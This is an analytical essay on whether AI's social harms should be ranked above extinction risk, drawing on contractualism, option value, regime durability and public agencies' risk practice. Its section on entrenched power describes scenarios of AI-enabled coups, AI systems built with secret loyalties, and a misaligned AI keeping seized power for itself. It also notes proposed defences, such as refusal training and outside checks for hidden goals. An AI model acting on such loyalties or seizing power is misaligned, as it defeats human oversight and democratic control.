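Another contractualist argument gives priority to known victims. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* holds that only actual people can provide the reasons contractualists require, so the standpoint of someone who certainly exists comes before one that may belong to nobody. A wrongly accused parent certainly exists, but there may never be a person killed by a rogue AI. This distinction is hard to apply to extinction, because everyone who would die in it next year can already be named, and only their deaths are uncertain.

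### What it costs to ignore the numbers

Refusing to add up different people's complaints has consequences that few governments could accept. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives on average, but the money could instead treat Donald, a dying man in a distant city. A strict contractualist must spend the money on Donald because they cannot add up the residents' complaints.

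Curran says this is hard to accept and looks for ways to avoid it. One is to judge a programme of disaster prevention as a whole. A country that prepares for enough floods, earthquakes and eruptions can be nearly sure of saving somebody, which gives that person a strong complaint if the country does nothing. But a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone would still fail the strict test, and a useless project could pass it by being included in a successful programme.

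The other way is to ask why success is unlikely. Engineers know how to build houses that withstand earthquakes, so the only doubt is whether an earthquake will come, and over a long enough period one probably will. By contrast, Curran thinks people have little power over the far future even if a catastrophe is likely. Applied to AI, this reasoning favours defences that reliably work when needed, such as stockpiled protective equipment for a pandemic, over alignment research that may not work at all. It would therefore treat some catastrophic misuse differently from misalignment, and give that misuse more attention than the ranking's defenders want.

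Frick's version has another problem. Suppose that exactly one person in a million will die of a disease, nobody knows who, and giving everyone a pill would save that person but make everyone sick for a day. If each person would rather run the risk than feel sick, everyone has a complaint against giving out the pill and nobody has a complaint against withholding it. On Frick's version, the government must then withhold the pill, even though someone is certain to die without it. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that this approach gives known victims implausibly high priority over statistical ones, and argues that preventing a small risk of serious harm to many people should sometimes come before saving a few from certain harm.

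Frick doesn't treat contractualism as the whole of morality, so other considerations can outweigh these complaints. That makes the view much more believable, but it also allows the number of people affected to matter again. A minister who diverts money from Donald to the volcano because ten million people live there is weighing harms by size again, and needs to know how likely an eruption is. Curran suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently rescue people like Jones and also attend to catastrophic risks.

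### Whether people who never exist can complain

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. From a contractualist perspective, she accepts two of them, that it would bring pain or death to existing people and that it would cause psychological trauma. She rejects the other two, that it would stop millions of people from being born and that it would end rational life and civilization. A person who is never created doesn't exist to bear a burden, and so has no complaint. Her view therefore conflicts with the many arguments for putting extinction first that count the people it would prevent from being born.

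Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply with an idea from Parfit's last paper. Coming into existence can be good for someone even though it isn't better for them than never existing, because a person who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare. So a couple who would have a happy child can have a reason to have it for the child's sake. Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists ignore this reason because they focus on burdens and forget benefits.

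They also avoid the absurd conclusion that nearly every ordinary act wrongs someone. This would follow if never existing were as bad as being forced to live a life without any value, since nearly every ordinary act changes who is later conceived. On their view, the claim to be created can be weaker than a living person's claim to help. They add that being created for a life of misery would plainly be against someone's interests, which suggests that the interests of possible people count for something.

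Even if they are right, contractualists have little reason to put extinction first. Rethink Priorities notes that a man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so the chance of a given couple conceiving any particular child is roughly one in 700 quadrillion. A complaint discounted by that chance has almost no weight. Curran grants future people the same claims as the living but reaches a similar conclusion, because present-day efforts can do so little to improve each distant person's prospects.

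For someone who adds up losses, Finneron-Burns' argument brings the break-even probability back to the figure for living people only, which was 0.12% in the earlier example with equally effective effort. It can't raise the figure further, because the deaths of everyone now alive still count. According to Thorstad, one way to resist calling a future without humans a catastrophe is to deny that creating happy people improves the world. That may be a good reply if people choose to have no more children, but it is a poor one if an AI kills them.

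Giving future people full moral weight doesn't necessarily make extinction the top priority either. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that existential risk should be the only priority only if the likely futures are all either extremely good or nearly worthless. If many futures fall in between, people can also help their descendants by improving the kind of society that survives.

### Who decides which risks matter

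Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence and behind much of the worry about it. They call these ideas the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym covering transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related movements. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their claim that these ideas descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other prejudices persist in the movement to build artificial general intelligence. They argue that developers harm marginalized groups and centralize power while using talk of "safety" to escape accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also traces extinction-focused safety research to transhumanism and to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals.

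Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a less historical objection in a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI's risks within the social systems around it. That November, Lazar co-organised a workshop at Stanford that brought together safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, said that much safety work notably omitted community advocacy groups. Lazar and colleagues had already asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted systems that might threaten humanity.

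The standard reply to Gebru and Torres is that the origin of a concern doesn't settle whether it is justified. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two founders of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, yet researchers detect racial discrimination using methods the two men developed. Swoboda and colleagues accordingly judge arguments about existential risk separately from the people who make them.

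A more specific reply is that the case for preventing catastrophe doesn't need the TESCREAL ideas, since cost-benefit studies like Jones's can be limited to people alive today. A claim's origins matter more when outsiders can't check it. Extinction forecasters with the same background may make the same mistakes, which is a reason to consult a wider group and to trust any single estimate less.

Who decides is also a question of legitimacy, and people can have a right to a say even when the experts are correct. But choosing a fair procedure doesn't settle which harms will get priority. The surveys suggest that a more representative body would give everyday harms more attention, though respondents rarely had to divide a budget. The same body might also vote to stop developing superintelligent AI, which many people who fear extinction would welcome.

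Mike Solana, a venture capitalist quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, complains that broadening "safety" confuses threats to civilization with disputes about diversity in generated images. He is right that these are different problems, and a single label can hide a choice between them. But some remedies serve people worried about either one. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with well-defined purposes instead of artificial general intelligence, because engineers can test well-defined systems properly. People who fear losing control of a general-purpose AI could support the proposal for the same reason.

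## Whether entrenched power is as irreversible as extinction

Supporters of the 2023 extinction statement argued that a society can recover from concentrated power but not from extinction. Someone who ranks social harms first can reply that AI might make a ruling group impossible to remove, making its power as permanent as extinction.

### What irreversibility adds to a loss

An irreversible decision has a hidden drawback because it stops people from acting on what they learn later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed this drawback for a government choosing whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging.

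In an invented version, clearing the forest now earns 10 units this decade and 60 in the next. Preserving it earns nothing this decade. In the next decade the forest will be worth either 20 or 100 to visitors, with equal probability, and the government will learn which before that decade starts. If the forest is still standing, the government can then keep it or clear it for the 60 units.

- Clear it now: 10 + 60 = 70
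- Preserve it in both decades, whatever the news: ½ × 20 + ½ × 100 = 60
- Preserve it now and decide later: ½ × 60 + ½ × 100 = 80

Waiting is better than clearing the forest now, because the government can still clear it later if visitors turn out not to value it much. A government that ignored the chance to learn this would clear the forest now, since 70 is more than 60. The flexibility of waiting adds 20 units, called the option value, which Arrow and Fisher would subtract from the benefits of clearing now. According to the OECD, option value exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

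Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that irreversibility alone is no reason for alarm. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, and so is spending an afternoon playing tennis. Many other losses can be reversed at some expense, as when people replant a forest. Sunstein concludes that permanence often matters only because it makes a serious harm more serious. An analyst who has counted every year of life lost to extinction has therefore already counted its permanence, and should add a further penalty only for the lost chance to learn.

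Sunstein writes that people also call a loss irreversible when it destroys something unique, such as a species, that they don't value on the same scale as money. Human extinction fits that description better than any other loss, but by Sunstein's account this sense of irreversibility doesn't favor any particular policy, so it can't settle how to rank the harms.

Precautions can also have irreversible effects. Sunstein's example is a country that replaces some of its coal power with nuclear power to protect the climate. With AI, a government might watch everyone's messages and purchases to stop terrorists from making a pathogen, and then use the same system to stay in office indefinitely.

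### How long a regime lasts

Suppose that a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year, however old it is. It will last 50 years on average (1 ÷ 0.02) and has a 36% chance of surviving its first 50 years (0.98⁵⁰). If AI cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, the dictatorship will last 1,000 years on average and has a 95% chance of surviving its first 50. The yearly chance of reversing extinction is zero. *Until the stars burn out*, an essay on futures that AI might lock in, points out that even a minuscule yearly chance of ending adds up, so a very stable regime could still end long before the universe becomes uninhabitable.

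To compare the losses, suppose the regime rules the whole world and makes everyone's life 20% worse, and that humanity would otherwise have another 10,000 years. The table measures each loss in years of ordinary life for all of humanity. The last column counts only the next 40 years, roughly what people alive today have left.

| Outcome | Average length | Loss over 10,000 years | Loss over 40 years |
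|---|---|---|---|
| Regime with a 2% yearly chance of falling | 50 years | 10 | 5.5 |
| Regime with a 0.1% yearly chance of falling | 1,000 years | 200 | 7.8 |
| Regime that never falls | 10,000 years | 2,000 | 8 |
| Extinction | 10,000 years | 10,000 | 40 |

Making the regime twenty times as durable makes it twenty times as bad if harm is counted over 10,000 years, but only about 40% worse over 40 years, because most people now alive would be dead before the difference mattered. Permanence therefore matters mainly to people who give weight to future generations. Critics who reject longtermism can object strongly to AI-supported dictatorship, but arguing that it would last forever adds little to their case.

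Nobody knows how much AI would change a regime's yearly chance of losing power. If there is a 90% chance that this figure stays at 2% and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1%, the regime's expected duration is 145 years, and 100 of those years come from the less likely case. Anyone who ranks entrenched power by its long-run damage is relying largely on an unlikely but very bad scenario, as people who fear extinction do.

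### How AI could keep rulers in power

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup requires. A president could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only the president. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the armed forces might then adopt. Or a few people could keep to themselves an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

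An AI police force would also make power easier to keep, since it wouldn't mutiny. Regimes often change when a leader dies or the next generation loses interest in the founders' ideas, and AI might prevent that too. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a government that has an AI enforce a constitution, stores copies of the AI in several places, and reloads the original from time to time to check that its successors haven't drifted from its goals. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the essay, isn't very confident that anything like this will happen.

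Regimes fall for several reasons, so removing one of them may not help a ruler much. Suppose a regime's 2% yearly chance of falling consists of 1 percentage point from revolts and mutinies, 0.5 from foreign intervention and 0.5 from succession disputes. If AI prevented every revolt and mutiny, the yearly chance would still be 1%, and the average regime would last 100 years. To lower the chance to 0.1%, AI would also have to remove nearly all the risk from the other causes. Foreign armies ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, so a nearly permanent regime would probably have to dominate every rival or govern the whole world.

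People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues start from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also just by being needed. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so companies have to produce what people want. A state that relies on income tax has reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

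If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves nothing when machines can replace the strikers, and a state that taxes AI companies' profits needs its citizens' goodwill less. Companies that insist on human decision-makers lose business to those that don't. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist, because firms that no longer need workers can spend their wealth lobbying against laws that would protect people. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the most abusive governments of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Without that dependence, they argue, the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", and might even end in extinction if people could no longer afford land, energy and food.

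Oil states are a partial test of this argument, since their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the oil revenue begins. This supports the ranking's defenders, who want to protect institutions early. It also counts against the idea that the loss of human influence is inevitable.

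The argument that entrenched power would be permanent holds only if AI replaces people almost completely. If AI did 95% of a country's work but human technicians still had to keep the power stations running, those technicians could bring the government down by walking out. Partial automation could make most people poorer and weaker, but the government would still depend on some people who could refuse to work.

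### Decisive and accumulative risk

Social damage could also build up into a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this accumulative risk with the decisive kind that most writers have in mind, such as a sudden AI takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". On the accumulative account, each cyberattack, disinformation campaign or wave of job losses leaves society a little less able to cope with the next, until a modest shock sets off failures that spread between systems and civilization never recovers.

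If Kasirzadeh is right, social harms and existential risks aren't separate categories, and the two sides of this debate may be worried about different stages of the same process. Hinton, by contrast, said in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious".

The accumulative account is weakest at its last step. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would make a society's collapse irreversible, so nobody can tell how close any society is to that point. Societies have recovered from enormous shocks. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, yet trade and government revived. A permanent collapse would have to be worse than that, or something would have to prevent the survivors from rebuilding.

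Narayanan and Kapoor accept only part of this account, because they doubt that the accumulated harm would be existential. They don't defend this doubt where they state it, but the rest of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests their reasons. They think slow adoption would give institutions time to adapt, and they reject a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. Their ranking also depends on this doubt, because they define systemic risks as risks below the catastrophic and existential level. If inequality and democratic decline led to an irreversible collapse, those harms would belong to the group they rank lower.

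### A dilemma for the ranking

If AI makes rulers harder to remove but not impossible to remove, their rule is less permanent than extinction. Entrenched power might still deserve priority over extinction because it is more likely or easier to prevent, but its permanence would not be a reason to rank it higher.

If AI does make the rule of those in power permanent, that is an existential catastrophe. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) follows Ord in counting both extinction and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as existential catastrophes. A defender of the ranking would then be placing one existential risk above another and would need to estimate how likely each is, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do.

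A permanent regime would probably also require more capable AI than "AI as Normal Technology" predicts. The paper describes a future in which people and organizations keep control and more and more jobs consist of supervising AI. A dictator would still depend on those supervisors. The paper doesn't claim that progress will stop there, but it treats predicting what comes next as futile, so it offers no support for a forecast of permanent rule. If AI that could replace the supervisors is coming soon, then AI is not a normal technology and the paper's argument for the ranking no longer applies.

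Dictatorships can last a long time without advanced AI. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. But if every regime had a 2% chance of falling each year, about one in five would last 78 years, so a single long-lived dynasty is poor evidence that rulers have found a way to stay in power forever.

The best reply to the dilemma is that a harm can last for generations without being permanent. Facial recognition and automatic message scanning might help police find organizers before a protest starts, cutting a regime's yearly chance of falling from 2% to 0.5%. The regime would then last 200 years on average instead of 50, and its police wouldn't need superhuman AI.

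Whether such a regime would outrank extinction depends on whose lives count. This comparison again assumes that the regime makes everyone's life 20% worse, that effort is equally effective against both dangers, and that both would begin at the same time. Over the 40 years that matter to people now alive, each person would lose the equivalent of 7.3 years of ordinary life under the regime and 40 years through extinction. The regime therefore ranks higher if it is at least 5.5 times as likely as extinction. Its probability would have to be at least about 2% using the superforecasters' median extinction estimate of 0.38%, or about 17% using the AI experts' 3%. If the regime ruled only a quarter of humanity, these thresholds would rise to about 8% and 66%.

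Over 10,000 years, the worldwide regime would have to be 250 times as likely as extinction. Its probability would have to be 95% if the superforecasters' extinction estimate is right, and above 100%, which is impossible, if the experts' is. The reply therefore works well for people who care mostly about those alive today and trust the lower forecasts. It fails for longtermists unless social harm is far easier to prevent than extinction.

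### Weak institutions as a cause of catastrophe

Social harm could also matter because it makes other disasters more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Ord's term "existential risk factor" for conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely, or weaken the response to one, without necessarily causing it. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most people alive but lead governments to build deadlier weapons.

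Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can have a similar effect. Talk of an AI race between the United States and China can discourage the two countries from cooperating on other dangers, including pandemics and nuclear weapons. Large technology companies can also resist governments that try to regulate them. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

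Bales explains how one harm can make another worse. Inequality causes resentment and unrest, which leave a government less able to act. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can shield themselves from many of the effects, so the people with the most influence have the least reason to fix them. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. A society in this state would be worse at stopping a pandemic or a power-seeking AI.

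Each of these links is plausible, but Bales deliberately leaves out ways AI might strengthen institutions, such as by improving cyber defence. Bales aims to show that the danger deserves study, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The break-even calculation shows how much this argument could add. Keep S and C for the direct losses from systemic harm and catastrophe, and let q be the part of the probability p that exists only because AI has weakened institutions. If effort is equally effective against both, systemic harm comes first when:

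S + q × C > p × C

If C is 8.2 billion lives and p is 3%, S must exceed 246 million life-equivalents when weak institutions add nothing to the risk. If they account for one of the three percentage points, S need only exceed 164 million. The argument then lowers the threshold by a substantial third, but it ranks systemic harm first regardless of S only if every path to catastrophe depends on weakened institutions. It also makes the ranking depend more on the probability of catastrophe, because most of the benefit of protecting a free press would now come from the disasters it helped to avert.

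Catastrophic misuse can also help entrench power. After an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag in February 1933, Hitler's government used the attack to suspend civil liberties by emergency decree. An engineered pandemic could give a would-be dictator a much better excuse, so work against catastrophic misuse also protects democracy.

Entrenched power and misalignment are connected in a similar way. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that people who attempt such a coup have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and can't easily use human staff to control it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. Making AI obedient would prevent this, but it would also give the plotters a more reliable army. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to stop people from losing influence. Davidson and his co-authors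 recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and having outsiders check them for secret loyalties. These checks could also help reveal a system's own hidden goals.

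## How public agencies rank frequent harms against rare disasters

Governments had to weigh everyday harms against rare disasters long before AI. A health ministry funds both heart clinics and vaccine stockpiles, and a safety regulator handles both falls from ladders and explosions at chemical plants. Officials have developed several methods for setting priorities, some of which favour preventing everyday harms while others favour preventing rare disasters.

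### Healthy years lost

Health agencies often measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit that the World Bank popularised in 1993. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived in ill health × severity)

Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. A death 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and 30 years lived with a condition of severity 0.2 count as 6.

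Analysts usually measure disease burden one year at a time, so common diseases dominate the results. Coronary heart disease killed about 9 million people in 2019 and accounted for roughly 180 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), about 7% of the world total. Covid-19 contributed nothing to the 2019 total because it had barely begun to spread.

Heart disease kills more people than pandemics do, even when deaths are averaged over a period long enough to include pandemics. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If a pandemic like that comes once a century, it kills about 150,000 people a year on average, a sixtieth of the toll of heart disease. Before Covid, the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated a much higher average for influenza pandemics because they allowed for rare but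 very severe ones. Their figure was 720,000 deaths a year, about a twelfth of the toll of heart disease.

A ranking by size can favour the frequent harm even when the analyst treats the rare one fairly, but the next million dollars may still do more good if spent on the rare one. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that donors gave about $374 million for pandemic preparedness in 2019, less than 1% of international health aid. In 2016, an international commission had recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide, about 65 cents a person. The International Monetary Fund later projected that Covid would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. A loss of that size once a century averages $138 billion a year, so the commission's programme would pay for itself if it prevented 3.3% of the loss.

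Nobody knows whether it would have prevented that much. An index published in October 2019 rated the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both then had high death rates. Britain's public list of possible emergencies had put pandemic influenza at or near the top since 2008, but the foreword to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) concedes that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been". Officials had planned mainly for an illness like influenza. According to an update from the UK government (2025), the Cabinet Office now takes a stronger lead on dangers that would affect the whole country at once, such as pandemics and national power cuts.

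Health agencies also tend to compare emergencies only with other emergencies. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first overall comparison of health threats, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, which looks five years ahead. UKHSA ranked respiratory infections with pandemic potential first. The assessment covers infections, environmental hazards and other acute emergencies, so it leaves out heart disease.

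Measuring harm in DALYs would do less to support ranking AI's social harms first than people who hold that view might expect. A rigged election or a loss of trust in the news adds no DALYs unless it makes people ill. If each of the 40,000 parents recognised as victims of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal had two years of depression with a severity of 0.4, the total would be 32,000 DALYs, as much as 800 people dying 40 years early. That is a serious harm, but the figure leaves out the injustice, which is what most people remember about the case.

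### Limits on large accidents

A chemical plant can run for decades without an accident and then kill hundreds of people, so a yearly death toll is a poor guide to its safety. Engineers instead estimate how often an accident might kill N or more people and plot that frequency against N. A regulator can then draw a limit line, which the plant's curve should stay below. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, gives the general formula:

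permitted yearly frequency of N or more deaths = C / N^α

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how steeply the limit falls as the number of deaths, N, rises. If α is 1, the rule is risk-neutral, meaning that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. The Netherlands sets C at one in 1,000 and α at 2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times as rare.

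| Deaths in one accident | Risk-neutral limit with the same C | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 1 million years | once in 1 billion years |

Raising the death toll from 10 to 1,000 therefore cuts the permitted frequency 100-fold under the risk-neutral rule and 10,000-fold under the Dutch rule. Dutch authorities use the line as a reference and may approve a plant that exceeds it, but they must justify every approval, including those for plants within it.

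Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is more lenient. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if engineers expect it more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch formula would allow such an accident only once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter. The two limits serve different purposes, because HSE also expects companies to keep reducing a tolerable risk until further cuts would be unreasonably costly. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold dangerous substances, says inspectors don't currently enforce such cuts when the only concern is the number of people who might die together.

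HSE based the British figure on the risk from the industrial complex at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable once its owners had made improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

Each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one, so a government that spends more per life to prevent large accidents will save fewer lives overall. But a disaster can destroy a town that would have survived the same number of separate deaths. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Jongejan (2008) found that the Dutch government's industrial limits penalised large accidents heavily, while its cost-benefit studies of flood defences counted every death equally. This difference may be justified because people who live behind a dike share its benefits, whereas a chemical company imposes a danger on its neighbours. The same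 reasoning would support giving extra weight to large accidents caused by AI companies, since they also impose a danger on others.

HSE has also given priority to a small, frequent harm. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of dying from the domestic use of gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level HSE usually considers broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were endangering tenants to save the cost of simple safety checks. Critics who put AI's present harms first reason similarly when they stress who is responsible for a wrongful arrest or an unpaid wage.

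### Keeney's conflict between equity and avoiding catastrophe

Avoiding large disasters can conflict with treating people equally. Suppose that 100 people each face an independent 1% chance of death, while another 100 share a single 1% chance that all of them die. In both groups, each person's risk is 1% and an average of one person dies.

Suppose 100 people each face a 1% risk of death. If the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies but only about a 0.3% chance that five or more do. If the risk is shared, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophe will prefer the independent risks, while someone who wants people to have equal outcomes will prefer the shared risk, because everyone either lives or dies together.

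Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a concern for equal risks can lead to the same clash. The idea is easiest to see with two people. In one arrangement, the first person is certain to die and the second is safe. In the other, each has an independent 50% chance of death. Somebody who wants to balance individual risks will choose the second arrangement. The first always causes exactly one death, while the second causes none, one or two, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. If u(n) is the value of an outcome with n deaths, then:

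¼ u(0) + ½ u(1) + ¼ u(2) > u(1), so u(0) + u(2) > 2 u(1)

Keeney showed that anyone who consistently prefers more equal risks, and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must prefer a gamble to a known number of deaths equal to its average. They would have to prefer an even chance of no deaths or two to one certain death. In the example with 100 people, they would have to prefer the 1% chance that everyone dies.

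Most people seem to feel the opposite of what Keeney proposed. Two years later, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott tested his idea in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*. They compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a group with independent risks that would cause one death on average. Most of the people they studied cared more about avoiding a large death toll than about spreading the risk.

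Regulators can avoid the contradiction by considering more than the number of deaths. Both the Dutch and the British set one limit on the risk to any individual and another on accidents that kill many people. Keeney also assumed that people's risks were independent, and *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) says many other early results in the field do too. Human extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk. Because it would kill everyone, a regulator concerned only with equal outcomes would rank AI's social harms above it, but hardly anyone thinks this equality makes extinction less bad.

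### Britain's two risk registers

The British government keeps sudden emergencies and slow damage on separate lists. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response. For each one, officials describe the worst plausible scenario, leave out highly unlikely variations, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They look two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five years ahead for everything else.

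The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers slow damage from 26 long-term problems, including climate change, disinformation and AI. It doesn't assign them probabilities, because officials think the usual methods work poorly for problems that are always present and affect many parts of society. The AI entry lists biased decisions, lost jobs and the market power of a few large companies. It also includes the risk that AI could help criminals launch cyberattacks or design biological weapons, so the government's "chronic" risks are not the same as the "systemic" risks in this debate.

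The July 2026 edition of the register keeps this arrangement. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still uses AI as an example of a chronic risk, and it rates a pandemic as having a 5% to 25% chance over five years and a catastrophic impact. But officials who manage acute risks must now show how chronic ones could make them worse. The new register also has entries for interference in democracy and for a large digital failure, which was added because of the CrowdStrike outage. Some social harms can therefore be included in the emergency list once somebody describes them as events.

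Loss of control over AI is on a third list, the technology department's own AI risk register. The Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) said so in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, after a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. In another answer under the same title, the technology minister Narayan (2026) said that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to a funding programme of up to £27 million for alignment research. The House of Lords Library notes that in October 2025 MI5, the domestic security service, named loss of control as a potential future threat.

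Moving it to the main register wouldn't show how much it matters. In the 2025 edition, the highest score for fatalities starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so human extinction would score the same as a severe dam collapse. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%. The AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction by 2100 comes to 0.19% over five years if the risk is spread evenly, and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to 0.02%. Both would get the lowest score, and officials might leave extinction out as too unlikely. The scale is reasonable for planners deciding how many ambulances to have ready, but it can't settle a dispute about extinction.

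The government builds general capacities, such as stockpiles and response teams, that are useful whatever causes an emergency. This is the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it lets officials put off deciding which danger is worst.

### The EPA's comparison of 1987

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to compare very different dangers. About 75 of its managers and specialists assessed 31 environmental problems for a report called *Unfinished Business*. They compared the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage and economic losses, and didn't try to combine the results.

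The experts placed indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, among the worst causes of cancer. The EPA estimated at the time that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung-cancer deaths a year. The experts were less worried about hazardous waste sites, which ranked near the top of the public's concerns and received a large share of the agency's effort. The report concluded that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' estimates of risk.

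Radon supports the view that dramatic dangers crowd out ordinary ones. But the experts also thought the EPA was doing too little about global warming and ozone depletion, where most of the damage lay in the future and the estimates depended on models. The public wasn't necessarily wrong to fear waste sites, since people might reasonably object more to a company's poison than to a natural gas in their basement. The EPA's staff had deliberately left such considerations out. They had also ignored how easily each problem could be controlled, so their lists are little help in deciding where the next dollar would do the most good.

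### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Governments do pay to guard against some disasters that will almost certainly not happen soon. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. NASA had done so by 2011. It spent only about $4 million on the search in 2009, and the budget had grown to $40 million by 2014.

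In December 2024 the same system of telescopes found 2024 YR4, the asteroid that Narayanan and Kapoor use to explain speculative risk. It was about 60 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. In late January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the level at which an international network of observatories issues a formal warning. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to a few thousandths of a per cent within a week.

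It is normal for an asteroid's estimated probability of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Early observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the day it could hit. As astronomers shorten the strip, the Earth takes up a larger share of it and the probability rises, then drops once the strip no longer includes the Earth. In this case, a few weeks of observation removed the doubt, so nobody had to weigh a deflection mission against spending on schools or hospitals.

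Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as a danger to humanity on which governments rightly spend little. The history of that spending suggests instead that governments will pay to guard against a very unlikely disaster when watching for it is cheap and the results are clear. Research on misaligned AI meets the first condition better than the second. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on who is watching it, and every new measurement improves the same forecast. But AI developers keep changing the systems that researchers measure, so a reassuring result for one model may not apply to the next.

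### Applying these precedents to AI

Burden measures and the EPA's findings on radon are the best precedents for putting frequent harms first, and HSE's action on gas adds a reason to do so when someone is clearly at fault. The Dutch accident limits are the strongest precedent for putting rare disasters first. HSE takes a similar view, holding that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

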